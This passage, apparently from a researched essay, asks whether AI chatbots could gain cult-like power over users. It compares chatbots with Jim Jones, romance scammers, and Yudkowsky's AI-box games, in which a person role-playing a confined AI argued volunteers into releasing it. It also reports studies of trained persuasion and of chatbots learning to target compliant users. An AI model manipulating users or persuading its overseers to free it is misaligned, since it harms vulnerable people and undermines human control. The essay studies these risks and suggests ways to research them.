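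These forums are much worse at supervision. Members usually can't tell whether a stranger with a pseudonym has left her husband or gone to the airport as instructed, and they have no hold over her home or income. She can leave by closing a browser tab, though she may lose friends who understood her. Forums can also weaken a chatbot's influence. A woman who thought she was the only prophet may doubt it when she finds 50 others with the same revelation, and some people have formed support groups for those harmed by chatbots.

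Nobody has compared users who belong to these communities with similar users who don't, so it is unclear how strong either effect is. Researchers could ask new members what their AI has suggested and what they did in response, then repeat the questions some months later. They would also need to question people who talk to the same kind of chatbot but have never joined a forum.

### From cult leaders to superhuman persuasion

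Jim Jones led more than 900 people to their deaths, so extreme persuasion can seem obviously possible. The argument is that if a person can do that by talking, an AI that is better with words could do more, and to far more people at once. In October 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly predicted, though not on the basis of cults, that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence.

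Others doubt that anyone has such power over people. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are hard to fool, and that demagogues succeed mainly by voicing what their audience already thinks. Gwern Branwen's *Notes on Brainwashing & ‘Cults’* concludes that because brainwashing doesn't work, it would not be an easy way to control even a human mind copied onto a computer.

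Jonestown is a poor measure of persuasion. Nearly 300 of the dead were children, who had no real choice, and armed guards surrounded the adults. Jones had also moved his followers to a remote jungle settlement long before he asked them to die.

Leaders may gather people who are ready to follow someone rather than persuade people who aren't. Suppose one person in 1,000 would follow almost any confident prophet. A preacher who reaches a million people can then find 1,000 followers without changing anyone's character. The low retention rates in Barker's study fit this explanation, as do several cases in Gwern's notes. Steven Hassan, who later devised the BITE model, recruited only two people in his first three months in the Unification Church. The CIA tried to control people with drugs and electric shocks but failed to produce a single programmable agent.

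Selection can't explain everything, though. Nothing suggests that the woman Barker calls Amy wanted to hijack anything when she joined a yoga group. Leaders probably attract people who are willing to begin, then change some of them over years. But much of that change may come from other members. The sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark, who studied early American converts to Moon's movement in the 1960s, found that friendships with members were central to conversion. If members have that much influence, a cult's success is weak evidence of its leader's persuasiveness, and an AI that matched his speeches would lack most of what made them effective.

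We also hear mainly about the leaders who succeeded. Many preachers as gifted as Jim Jones may have had only a dozen followers each. If luck and circumstances made much of the difference, extra skill would help an AI less than the argument assumes.

It is easier to show that someone can gain power over people through text. Americans reported losing $1.14 billion to romance scams in 2023, with a median loss of $2,000, according to the Federal Trade Commission. Many victims had never met the person they were paying. Scammers also ask victims to keep the relationship secret, and they do this without a commune or a threat of violence. But they write to enormous numbers of people, so their success also depends heavily on finding those who are susceptible.

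Beginning in 2002, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played the role of an AI locked inside a computer and tried to persuade volunteers to release him. Each volunteer had vowed not to, and talked with him by text for at least two hours. By his account, three of the five let him out. He has never published the conversations, and the volunteers risked at most some money, so the results are weak evidence about whether text could lead someone to give up her family. They do suggest that people can be too confident that text won't persuade them.

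Whether a more capable AI would be more persuasive depends on which capability improves. In the large British experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, training models specifically to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both mattered more than making the models bigger. An earlier test of 24 models found that the largest were barely more persuasive than much smaller ones when each wrote a single political message. In the benchmark by Yue and colleagues, manipulation scores didn't simply rise with general ability either.

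But political messages are a limited test. A person might change her mind about a tax after one conversation, whereas a group's leader may need years to get her to hand over her savings. Newer models are also much better than older ones at long tasks. Researchers could study this harmlessly by having a companion ask its long-term users to give up some of the money they are paid for participating. They would compare the users' responses with responses to the same request from an unfamiliar chatbot, and repeat the test with more and less capable models.

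More capable models might also be better at recognising who will comply, as Williams and Carroll's chatbots learned to do with simulated users. A widely used AI service that was no more persuasive than Jones could therefore gain more followers than he did by finding more of the people who were already willing to follow someone.
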